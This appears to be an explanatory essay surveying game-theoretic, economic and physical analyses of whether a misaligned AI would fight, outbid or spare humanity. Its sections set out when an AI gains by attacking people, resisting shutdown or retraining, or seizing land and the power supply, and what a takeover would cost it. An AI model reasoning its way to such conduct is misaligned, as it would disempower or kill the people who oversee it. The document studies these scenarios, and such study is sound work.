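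In the game, each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack means shutting down the AI, retraining it or bringing it under total control. An AI attack means permanently disempowering or destroying humanity.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

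If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither attacked.

The exact payoffs are unimportant, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attack benefits the attacker, that fighting destroys resources and that striking first is an advantage. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other versions of the game are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind to solve.

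Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Companies would still make the AI work for them but have to give up some of the value they got from it. The AI needs a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AI to leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is therefore enough for both, but 3,999 is not.

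### Replacing one fight with many deals

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful attack.

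The rights would keep the peace only if each side trusts the other to keep trading, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people can still force AI systems to work for them. Giving up that advantage would be evidence that people were serious about cooperating.

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only for extremely patient players. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 in total. For the total to exceed 5,000, the value must fall by less than 0.06% from one deal to the next.

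The model also assumes that an attack wipes out the attacker's earlier gains. An AI that makes 1,000 deals and then attacks successfully ends up with 5,000, not 8,000. If it could keep what it had earned, its past deals would give it no reason for restraint, and it would attack once the deals still to come were worth less than the gains from attacking.

Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial as evidence that trade discourages violence. In the trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. These results are encouraging, but in neither case could one side replace the other's workers with machines.

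Contract and property rights could also make an AI system more dangerous by making it rich. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win easily and then attack. They reply that without rights it would attack anyway, so rights could at worst delay the fight. But they recognise that the delay could be disastrous if people would have had a chance of winning the earlier fight but not the later one. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt the AI systems much more than it hurt people.

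### When land is worth more than labour

An AI system could trade with people for their resources alone, but only until it had bought everything it wanted. After that, Salib and Goldstein say, peace depends on people's work being worth something to it. They give the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and never has enough computer chips. Steering a repair robot uses chip time that it could spend on primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI could gain by paying them to look after its servers, even if its robots would do the job better.

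People do need energy. If the AI were short of energy instead of chips, it would do the repairs itself, since it would use less energy than a person. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would soon solve its energy problem, perhaps with nuclear fusion, and would then be short of chips again.

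Even then, the AI might do better by taking people's property. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better than not trading with them. It doesn't show that trading is better than robbing them. Let W be the value to the AI of people's future work and cooperation, after paying for it. Let C be the cost of taking what they have, including the risk of losing, and let L be the value of the land, energy and materials it would gain. The AI has a selfish reason to leave people alone only if

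W + C > L

For example, if W is 10, C is 5 and L is 12, people are safe. If better robots then reduce W to 2, people are no longer safe, even though the AI would lose as much in a fight as before.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to give up on cooperation. To ignore the costs of war, it would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to destroy those resources first. But a war only has to gain the AI more than it costs, which is easier the more land and energy the AI can use.

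### A negotiated settlement

Even if people's work were worth nothing to an AI, they could still offer not to fight it. Dung (2024) argued in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In an online discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett, now at the AI start-up Mechanize, disagreed with the assumption that a misaligned AI would fight people. He argued that war usually costs more than trade and carries more risk, so rational parties that can communicate and have enough information generally prefer a compromise. Economists already assume that strangers, companies and countries have completely different goals, but their models don't usually predict war. Barnett therefore sees no reason to expect war just because an AI has different values or more power.

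*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* reaches a similar conclusion from game theory and evolutionary biology, arguing that misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people or avoid them. Its examples involve agents that all have some power over one another, so they may not apply to an AI that people can no longer hurt.

Salib and Goldstein explain the logic of compromise by imagining a war that each side has a 50% chance of winning and that destroys a fifth of all resources. Fighting would leave each side with 40% of the original total on average, so both prefer an even split.

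The same reasoning shows how little people might get. If the AI would win with probability p and expects war to cost it a share k of all resources, it will refuse any deal that leaves it with less than p − k. The most people can get is therefore

1 − p + k

In the even contest, k is 10%, so people could get up to 60%. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1% from war, people could get at most 2%. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AI systems, considers an AI with a 99.9% chance of success that demands 99.9% of the reachable universe. It recommends that people accept the remaining 0.1% rather than fight and almost certainly lose, but describes being in that position as already a catastrophic failure.

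A thousandth of the reachable universe would be more than enough for everyone alive, but a thousandth of the Earth would be too little, since farming alone now uses about a third of its land. An AI just starting to expand might want the Earth's resources most while people still had nowhere else to live. Barnett's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some kind of deal, but not to expect one that would feed eight billion people.

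The deal would also have to last. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war, in which both sides would be better off striking a bargain but sometimes can't reach one or can't trust each other to keep it. He thinks both problems would be especially serious between AI systems and people.

One reason an AI and people might fight instead of making a deal is that their relative power could change quickly. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning today and will have a 99% chance in five years. It could promise people half of everything, but in five years it could break the promise and leave them with 2% or less. If people see this coming, they may prefer to fight now, when they can expect to get 40%. The AI can predict that, which gives it a reason to attack first. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities to prevent such shifts.

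The two sides might also disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war between AI systems and people would have no precedent. If the AI put its chance of winning at 99% and people put it at 50%, each might demand more than the other would give. The two sides would also find it difficult to agree on limits to the fighting. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but Goldstein points out that AI systems may have neither, so people might have no obvious matching promise to offer in return.

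Barnett faced similar objections in the discussion of Dung's paper. Another participant asked how people could know that an AI would not dispossess them once it was stronger, and noted that groups who consume a lot and produce little have often lost their property, as landlords did after communist takeovers. Barnett accepted that human irrationality could lead to a war with AI but didn't think war was the default. He said that people are already irrational, yet most of them are not living in a war zone at any given time. That is a fair answer to the worry about irrationality, but it doesn't explain what would make a much stronger AI keep its promises.

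Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because an AI has less to lose from conflict as its advantage over humans grows. In the extreme case, which he compares to people stepping on anthills, the AI would have no need to bargain.

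## Economic models of humans and AIs competing in a lawful market

AI systems could also ruin people lawfully, by outbidding them for land and energy. Comparative advantage will always leave people something worth doing, as people often reply, but that doesn't guarantee the work will pay enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a field

Suppose a person can produce 4 loaves of bread or repair 1 server in a day, and an AI-run robot can produce 20 loaves or repair 20 servers. The robot is better at both tasks, but it gives up one repair for each loaf it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a repair. Both gain if they trade at 2 loaves per repair, because the person gets a repair for 2 loaves instead of 4, and the robot gets 2 loaves for one repair instead of two.

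They gain compared with not trading. In this example, a person who needs 2 loaves a day to live is safe because anyone can produce 4 loaves alone, but doing so takes a field. Suppose companies can build and run as many robots as they like for 2.5 loaves a day each. A robot that produces 20 loaves could then pay up to 17.5 in rent for the land, or 3.5 loaves for the part of the field that yields 4. Competition between robots pushes the rent up to that level. A person who pays it keeps half a loaf, which is less than the 2 needed to live.

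Working for someone else pays no better. A robot will do a person's day of farming and baking for half a loaf, so no employer will pay a person more than that. The person still has a comparative advantage in bread, since a day of repairs would earn only an eighth of a loaf. They can still find work, but they starve on half a loaf a day. Someone who owns the field collects the rent as well as the half loaf and is no worse off than before.

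The economist Anton Korinek pointed out in an interview that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee terms of trade good enough for both sides to make a living (Pethokoukis 2022, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drew a harsher conclusion in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He argues that comparative advantage assumes workers continue to exist, but paying for their upkeep isn't always profitable, as the owners of working horses found once they had cars. He also sees no reason why people would produce more of what a superintelligence values from a given amount of land or sunlight than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that take what they want, but in a lawful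 market the same difference in productivity would raise rents beyond what people could pay.

### Korinek's model

Economists normally treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats them alike, as entities that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as Korinek put it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Each population grows when its members get more than their subsistence level and shrinks when they get less, as Thomas Malthus described for human populations in 1798.

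In the simplest version, the economy makes a single good, which can feed people or maintain machines:

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the fixed supply of land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how much work each human and each machine does. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. It implies that landowners receive a share α of output and that human and machine workers receive the rest.

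Suppose α is 1/2, there is one unit of land, and each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, output is the square root of the population, so the land supports a population of 1 (the unit could be a billion people). Wages cover half of what people need and land rent covers the other half.

If machines that do ten times as much work as humans for each unit of upkeep join this economy, a unit of machine work costs 0.1. The number of machines grows until a unit of work earns only 0.1. A unit of work earns 1/(2√E), where E is the total amount of work, so E rises to 25 and output to 5. A human does one unit of work and earns 0.1, a tenth of subsistence.

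What happens to people now depends on who owns the land, which earns 2.5 in rent. If people own all of it, the population grows until

Lₕ = 0.1Lₕ + 2.5

which gives about 2.8, nearly three times as many people as before. If they had kept their numbers at 1 instead, each would have 2.6 times subsistence. If machines own all the land and spend the rent on more machines, output rises to 10, the human wage falls to a twentieth of subsistence, and the human population dies out.

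The same equations give the cases in between:

| Who owns the land | Output | Human wage, as a share of subsistence | Human population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| People own all of it | 5 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| People own half | 7.6 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| People own 21% | 9 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Machines own all of it | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Economic output is highest in the case where no people are left. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need human customers, because machines can produce for other machines.

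The table treats people as one group, but someone without land would earn a tenth of what they need to survive, even if other people owned all the land, and would need help from those landowners.

### Three ways to avoid the decline

Korinek then returns to a general version with many goods and lets machines keep improving. He states that human wages and the human population tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds.

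In one case, AI systems own nothing, so all the rent goes to people. Korinek reads this case in two ways. People might own the machines outright, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", free to work for pay but earning only enough to cover their upkeep.

People are also safe if AI systems have no use for any of the scarce inputs needed to produce what people consume. An AI economy that ran entirely in space, on sunlight that would never have reached the Earth, might meet this condition, but one that used farmland for solar panels would not.

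Or human labour might remain essential to something AI systems need. If only people could maintain chip factories, for example, AI systems would have to pay them enough to live on. Human labour would stop being essential once machines could do those jobs.

The first condition is stricter than the worked example requires. In that example, people survive if they keep any fixed share of the land, because rent rises as machines improve. If machines did 100 times as much work as humans per unit of upkeep, the wage would fall to a hundredth of subsistence or less, but 2% of the land would support the original population. People die out only if their share of the land shrinks faster than the machines improve.

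Humanity's share of wealth could well shrink. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) presents a later version of the model, in which AI systems accumulate resources lawfully because they are more productive or more patient than people. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth and saved most of what they earned, so that their wealth grew by 10% a year while human wealth grew by 2%, they would own half of all wealth after about 61 years and 99% after about 122.

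These results describe where an economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. They also assume that people have more children whenever they can afford to, which people in rich countries no longer do. The wage result doesn't depend on this assumption, though, because the machines multiply regardless of what people do. Korinek saw early signs of such a contest in 2018, including rising programmer pay and land prices in Silicon Valley. That is weak evidence, because people own the technology companies that were bidding for the programmers and land.

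### Wages when machines can do every job

Later models look more closely at the path to full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks the tasks that make up human work by how much computation a machine needs to do them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a human can.) As computing improves, machines take over increasingly hard tasks. This lowers wages by displacing workers, but it also raises them by leading to more investment, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, but they collapse if machines reach the last task, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. Wages collapsed in both cases, even though output grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual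 scenario. Adding a fixed supply of minerals or other matter made the outlook for wages worse.

They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for humans even when machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing. But if the customers also live on wages, these jobs move money between people without helping them as a group to pay for land that AI systems also want.

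Matthew Barnett has argued that a misaligned AI would probably compromise with people rather than fight them. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he estimates a chance of about 1 in 3 that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and about 2 in 3 by 2125. The 2045 figure is lower because he hopes AI will speed up innovation enough to keep human work valuable for a while.

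He doesn't expect innovation to keep wages up in the long run, because physical limits will eventually stop it. Even 1% productivity growth a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scarce land and energy would then hold wages down again, as scarce land did for most of history. In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. But if AI systems can do the same work on less energy, the human population can shrink without making labour any scarcer, and wages can stay below what a person needs to live.

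Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more optimistic about wages. In his model, a person's work is worth the computing power it would take to replace it, so wages don't fall to zero, and people specialise in whatever work saves the most computing power. But the economy grows with the supply of computing power, and wages don't keep up. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At those figures, the work of ten billion people would account for about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

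Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a market that uses labour efficiently can't pay them less than that. The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, its workers have to outbid the AI economy for it, just as the bread-maker does.

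Restrepo acknowledges this and offers two replies. The first is that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The second is that even if it didn't, total income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Both Korinek's example and the bread example fit the second reply. In Korinek's, the wage falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but if people own all the land and their population stays at 1, their total income rises from 1 to 2.6. Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree less about people's prospects than their wage forecasts suggest. Those prospects depend mostly on whether the "we" who own the land includes everyone who needs to eat, and whether they keep owning it.

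### Who gets the rent

Barnett has since made the hopeful case himself. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from sources such as investments. But many people have very little income of this kind. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite Gini coefficients of 0.75 for wealth in the United States and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything.

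Automation doesn't always make scarce things more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when it does, for an economy whose members divide a fixed stock of resources M between automated goods, land and everything else. If they buy a quantity X of automated goods and each unit takes q resources to make, the total rent on land is

(β/γ) × (M − qX)

where β and γ measure how much they value land and everything else. Rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and spending on automated goods starts at 60, so that rent is 40. Automation then cuts the price of those goods by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy twelve times as many, they spend 72 and rent falls to 28.

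Song's result weakens any claim that AI must drive up the price of land, but it applies to a fixed group of buyers with fixed resources. In Korinek's model, machines are also buyers, and their numbers grow.

Song also finds that each person's access to the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of spending power and their share of the scarce asset. Someone with little of both gets little of the scarce good, however cheap manufactured goods become. Dividing the scarce asset equally usually reduces inequality, but it can increase inequality if the people with the least spending power had owned most of the asset.

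Governments could instead redistribute income. Growiec and his colleagues compare the main proposals and find that some would stop working as automation advances. In their model, chips, robots and other physical capital eventually become the bottleneck, so nearly all income goes to their owners, and the shares that go to human work and AI software shrink towards zero. A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, would raise money at first and then become irrelevant. A basic income would keep working if governments paid for it by taxing capital and raised it as capital income grew. "Universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the capital, would also keep working, but only if people could not sell or accumulate their stakes, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again.

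Korinek's own options include a guaranteed subsistence income and a "human reservation", meaning resources to which people have restricted property rights. In his model, a tax on land rent could support people just as owning land would. If machines owned all the land, a 21% tax on the rent, paid out to people, would support the original population. Growiec and his colleagues worry that capital would move to a tax haven, which land can't do.

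All of this depends on a government that is able and willing to tax the AI economy. Growiec and his colleagues describe a future in which autonomous AI systems respect human property but keep what they earn. The human economy then stagnates while the AI economy booms, and the human share of the total economy tends to zero. Humans and AIs might also come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and a capable enough AI might stop respecting human property. Growiec and his colleagues set aside the possibility of an AI takeover in their policy analysis.

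People could live well on a tiny share of a vast economy. In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, a reply to critics compared humanity to South Korea, which is poorer per person than the United States but has grown rich partly by trading with it. In the example where AI wealth grows by 10% a year, people own 1% of the total after 122 years, but they have about eleven times as much as they started with.

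That answer works well for anything AI systems can make more of, but less well for land. In Korinek's simple model, a small share of the land is enough because the rent from it buys food at the same price as machine upkeep, and machines make both more efficiently. If each person's food still took a fixed area to grow, 2% of the farmland would feed only 2% as many people as all of it. Better farming or factory-made food could change that, so the small-share argument depends on AI improving food production as well as chip production.

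### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property so that peace is worth more to them than war, but they assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* drops this assumption. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan describes the world Assadi has in mind, in which it might be the year 2100, AI systems do basically all the work, and people live off the land and companies they own.

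Assadi argues that AI systems would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. An AI that joined others in robbing humans would risk being robbed next, and fewer AI systems would work and invest if property were no longer safe. He compares this to Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it all, by amending the constitution or by force. He thinks they don't mainly because it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

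His argument holds only if there are many AI systems, none can win alone, and they can't coordinate well enough to do without property law. They must also reject a rule that protects only the property of AIs. Assadi thinks such a rule is less likely if AI systems spend decades working with people inside the same companies and under the same laws. He expects this gradual change, and puts the chance of an explosion of AI progress driven by software improving itself at only 5–10%.

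Even if he is right, secure property protects people only in what they own. AI systems could respect all property rights while tenants and wage earners went hungry, and owners could sell their property. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares humanity living on rents from an AI economy to the landowning aristocracies of pre-industrial societies. But those aristocracies also controlled politics, and humans in an AI economy might not.

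Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property, which would give them a reason to keep the peace. Korinek's first condition requires the opposite, because people are safest from being outbid when AI systems own nothing. An AI that owned property could use it to buy the land that people live on.

A government could try to get both kinds of protection by letting AI systems own chips and factories but not farmland, or by letting them own land and taxing the rent. Either rule would leave them with something to lose. The tax would have to be predictable, or AI systems might see it as the first step towards taking everything they have. An AI that badly wanted the land would have a reason to get the rule changed, and its wealth could help it do so.

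## Physical estimates of what sparing humanity would cost an AI

An AI economy could build enough factories and power plants to make the planet too hot to live on, which would kill people even if the AIs never outbid or robbed them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that if AI systems took over and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. The machines might boil the oceans, use living things for energy and materials, or take the Earth apart.

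An AI could avoid harming humanity by building more slowly or somewhere else. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much it would lose by doing so.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. A fusion plant emits no carbon dioxide, but it still warms the planet, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up in its fuel. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the effect by balancing the heat the Earth gains against the heat it radiates into space. Their formula amounts to

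ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15 °C), Q is the added heat and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs 71% of the 340 watts of sunlight that reach each square metre, according to NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget*. Over the whole surface, that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 6,500 times as much as people use. Waste heat is therefore negligible today, at 0.04 watts per square metre by Balbi and Lingam's estimate, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added.

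This changes quickly if energy use keeps doubling. The table shows the effect, assuming none of the energy comes from sunlight or wind.

| Doublings from today | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 9 | 8% | 5.5 °C |
| 10 | 16% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 63% | 38 °C |
| 13 | 127% | 65 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 °C of rapid warming might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water to space. Energy use would produce these amounts of warming after a little more than nine, ten and twelve doublings, respectively.

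The formula is deliberately simple. In one comparison it gives 0.36 °C of warming where detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, and Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate the real effect. But it gives the planet's eventual temperature, which would take time to reach because the oceans warm slowly. Better engineering wouldn't help much. Even if machines produced 90% less waste heat, they would reach each threshold only three or four doublings later.

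How soon this matters depends on the rate of growth. Energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate a doubling takes 41 years and ten doublings take about four centuries. An economy run by machines could grow much faster. A physicist interviewed on a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, used records of what industries buy from one another to estimate that an economy would double roughly once a year if labour were free. If energy use kept pace, ten doublings would take about ten years. An AI economy that started with 1% of today's energy use would need about seven more years to reach the same level.

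Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or fossil power, because most of the sunlight that panels capture would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam estimate that this added heat is at most about 30% of the heat from a nuclear or fossil plant supplying the same power. But panels need space, and covering the whole planet with perfectly black ones would warm it by about 27 °C and leave nowhere to grow food.

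Most people die of heat in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, its main scenario ends with an AI building more and more fusion plants until the Earth reaches temperatures that factories can withstand but humans can't, and the oceans then boil away as coolant. The heat figures support the first part of this story, but people would die of heat long before the oceans boiled away. Boiling them away would take about 900 years, even if machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun and all of it went into the water.

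### Collecting the Sun's light

Once industry on Earth approaches this limit, further growth has to happen in space. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times the power people use now. An AI could capture it by building a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how long machines working alone might take to enclose the Sun in solar collectors. They propose taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors, enough for a layer averaging half a millimetre thick around the Sun at Mercury's distance. The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These would power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines would make it into collectors. The new collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, speeding up the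 mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured energy reaches Mercury in usable form, that a tenth of this goes into launching material, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. By their figures, a finished collector takes about three days to replace the energy used to launch its material. The five years of processing therefore limit the speed, and an AI with faster factories would finish sooner.

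A full swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance would lie between the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight on Earth would hardly change for decades and then fade within a few years. The collectors would give off some heat as infrared radiation, so the Earth would not become as cold as empty space, but plants can't grow on infrared.

The AI could avoid this by leaving a gap between its collectors. Only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, less than a billionth, reaches the Earth. If the Sun were a point of light, the AI would lose only that much by moving collectors aside as the Earth passed. If it used simpler collectors that couldn't steer, it could leave a band empty all the way round, losing about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output.

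But because the Sun is not a point, collectors at Mercury's distance would need to leave a moving gap about 860,000 kilometres wide to keep its whole disc visible from Earth. The gap would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, while an empty band of the same width around the whole swarm would take up 0.7%. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, so the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out and reduce its loss towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would still take only a small share of the AI's resources, but the AI would have to keep up the steering or extra construction for as long as people needed the light.

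An AI could also build solar collectors outside the Earth's orbit. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a partial sphere at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3 °C. An AI that used this design would give up most of the Sun's energy, at least for a while.

*On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would want to take the Sun apart to build computers, because the Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light-years. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would then be no use, and the Earth would need artificial light. Replacing its sunlight for a billion years with perfectly efficient fusion-powered lamps would use only about one part in 100 billion of the Sun's mass.

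### What a delay would cost

An AI that planned to spread beyond the solar system could do without the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. If those galaxies are like ours, they contain around 10²¹ stars. The Earth and the Sun would matter to such an AI mainly because they are where it would start, and being careful with them would slow it down.

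In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year" and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt likewise expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year, with a loss of well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach.

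Armstrong and Sandberg's figures make it possible to check how much a delay costs. The universe is expanding, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are moving away too fast for any probe to catch. For probes at 99% of the speed of light, the limit is now about 13 billion light-years. Leaving a year later brings it about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the AI loses about

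3 × (1 light-year ÷ 13.3 billion light-years) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything it could have reached. That is one part in four or five billion for a year's delay, and about one part in 50 billion for a month's.

The length of the delay is much harder to check. Suppose an AI economy stops growing on Earth after six doublings, when it has warmed the planet by 0.7 °C, and carries out the next seven in space. If industry doubles every 12 months on Earth and every 13 months in space, the move delays the AI by seven months. If doubling takes twice as long in space as on Earth, the delay is seven years and the loss rises to about one part in 600 million, which is still very small but more than Greenblatt's one part in a billion. A delay of a century would raise the loss to about one part in 40 million.

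An AI would gain even less by killing people, animals and plants for the energy in their bodies. Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers there in a day, though he hadn't checked the figure in years. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which Christiano calls a rounding error.

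Greenblatt and Christiano conclude that even very slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to let them live. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would willingly spend more than that on many things, including preserving nature and honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI with a similar mix of minor concerns might well care a little about the civilisation that created it.

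An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because others do care. Greenblatt suggests that it could one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. More speculatively, it might expect a reward from distant civilisations it could never contact but whose behaviour it could predict. Soares thinks a deal with aliens is plausible, but whenever he has looked closely at one version of the argument about distant civilisations, he has found it to be "mumbojumbo".

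### Why an AI might not pay

Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not have a reason to spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. He compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but being rich doesn't give him a reason to. If he gave away his fortune in random gifts of $77, he would run out after a little over two billion of them, having paid for only a tiny fraction of the things that $77 could buy.

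Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the claim that an AI would leave people alone simply because space is big. Greenblatt and Christiano make a different claim, that the AI would probably care about people a little, and they agree that an AI with no such concern and no outside incentive would let people die. So the disagreement is about whether concern for humans is only one of countless goals an AI might have, or an especially likely one. Christiano finds it likely because people build AI systems and interact with them, and because he expects the preferences that emerge from training to be messy. In estimates not based on measurements, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, while a commenter on his notes would go no higher than 10–15%.

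Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would help living people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they accept that humans care a little about almost every idea they encounter, and that AI systems often encounter the idea of free people getting what they want. But they don't expect AI systems to adopt preferences as readily as humans do, and they call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target".

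In his reply to Christiano, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. The resulting animals might be very different from the ones they set out to save. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about human happiness might use the resources it had set aside for us to create a few trillion simple, contented minds.

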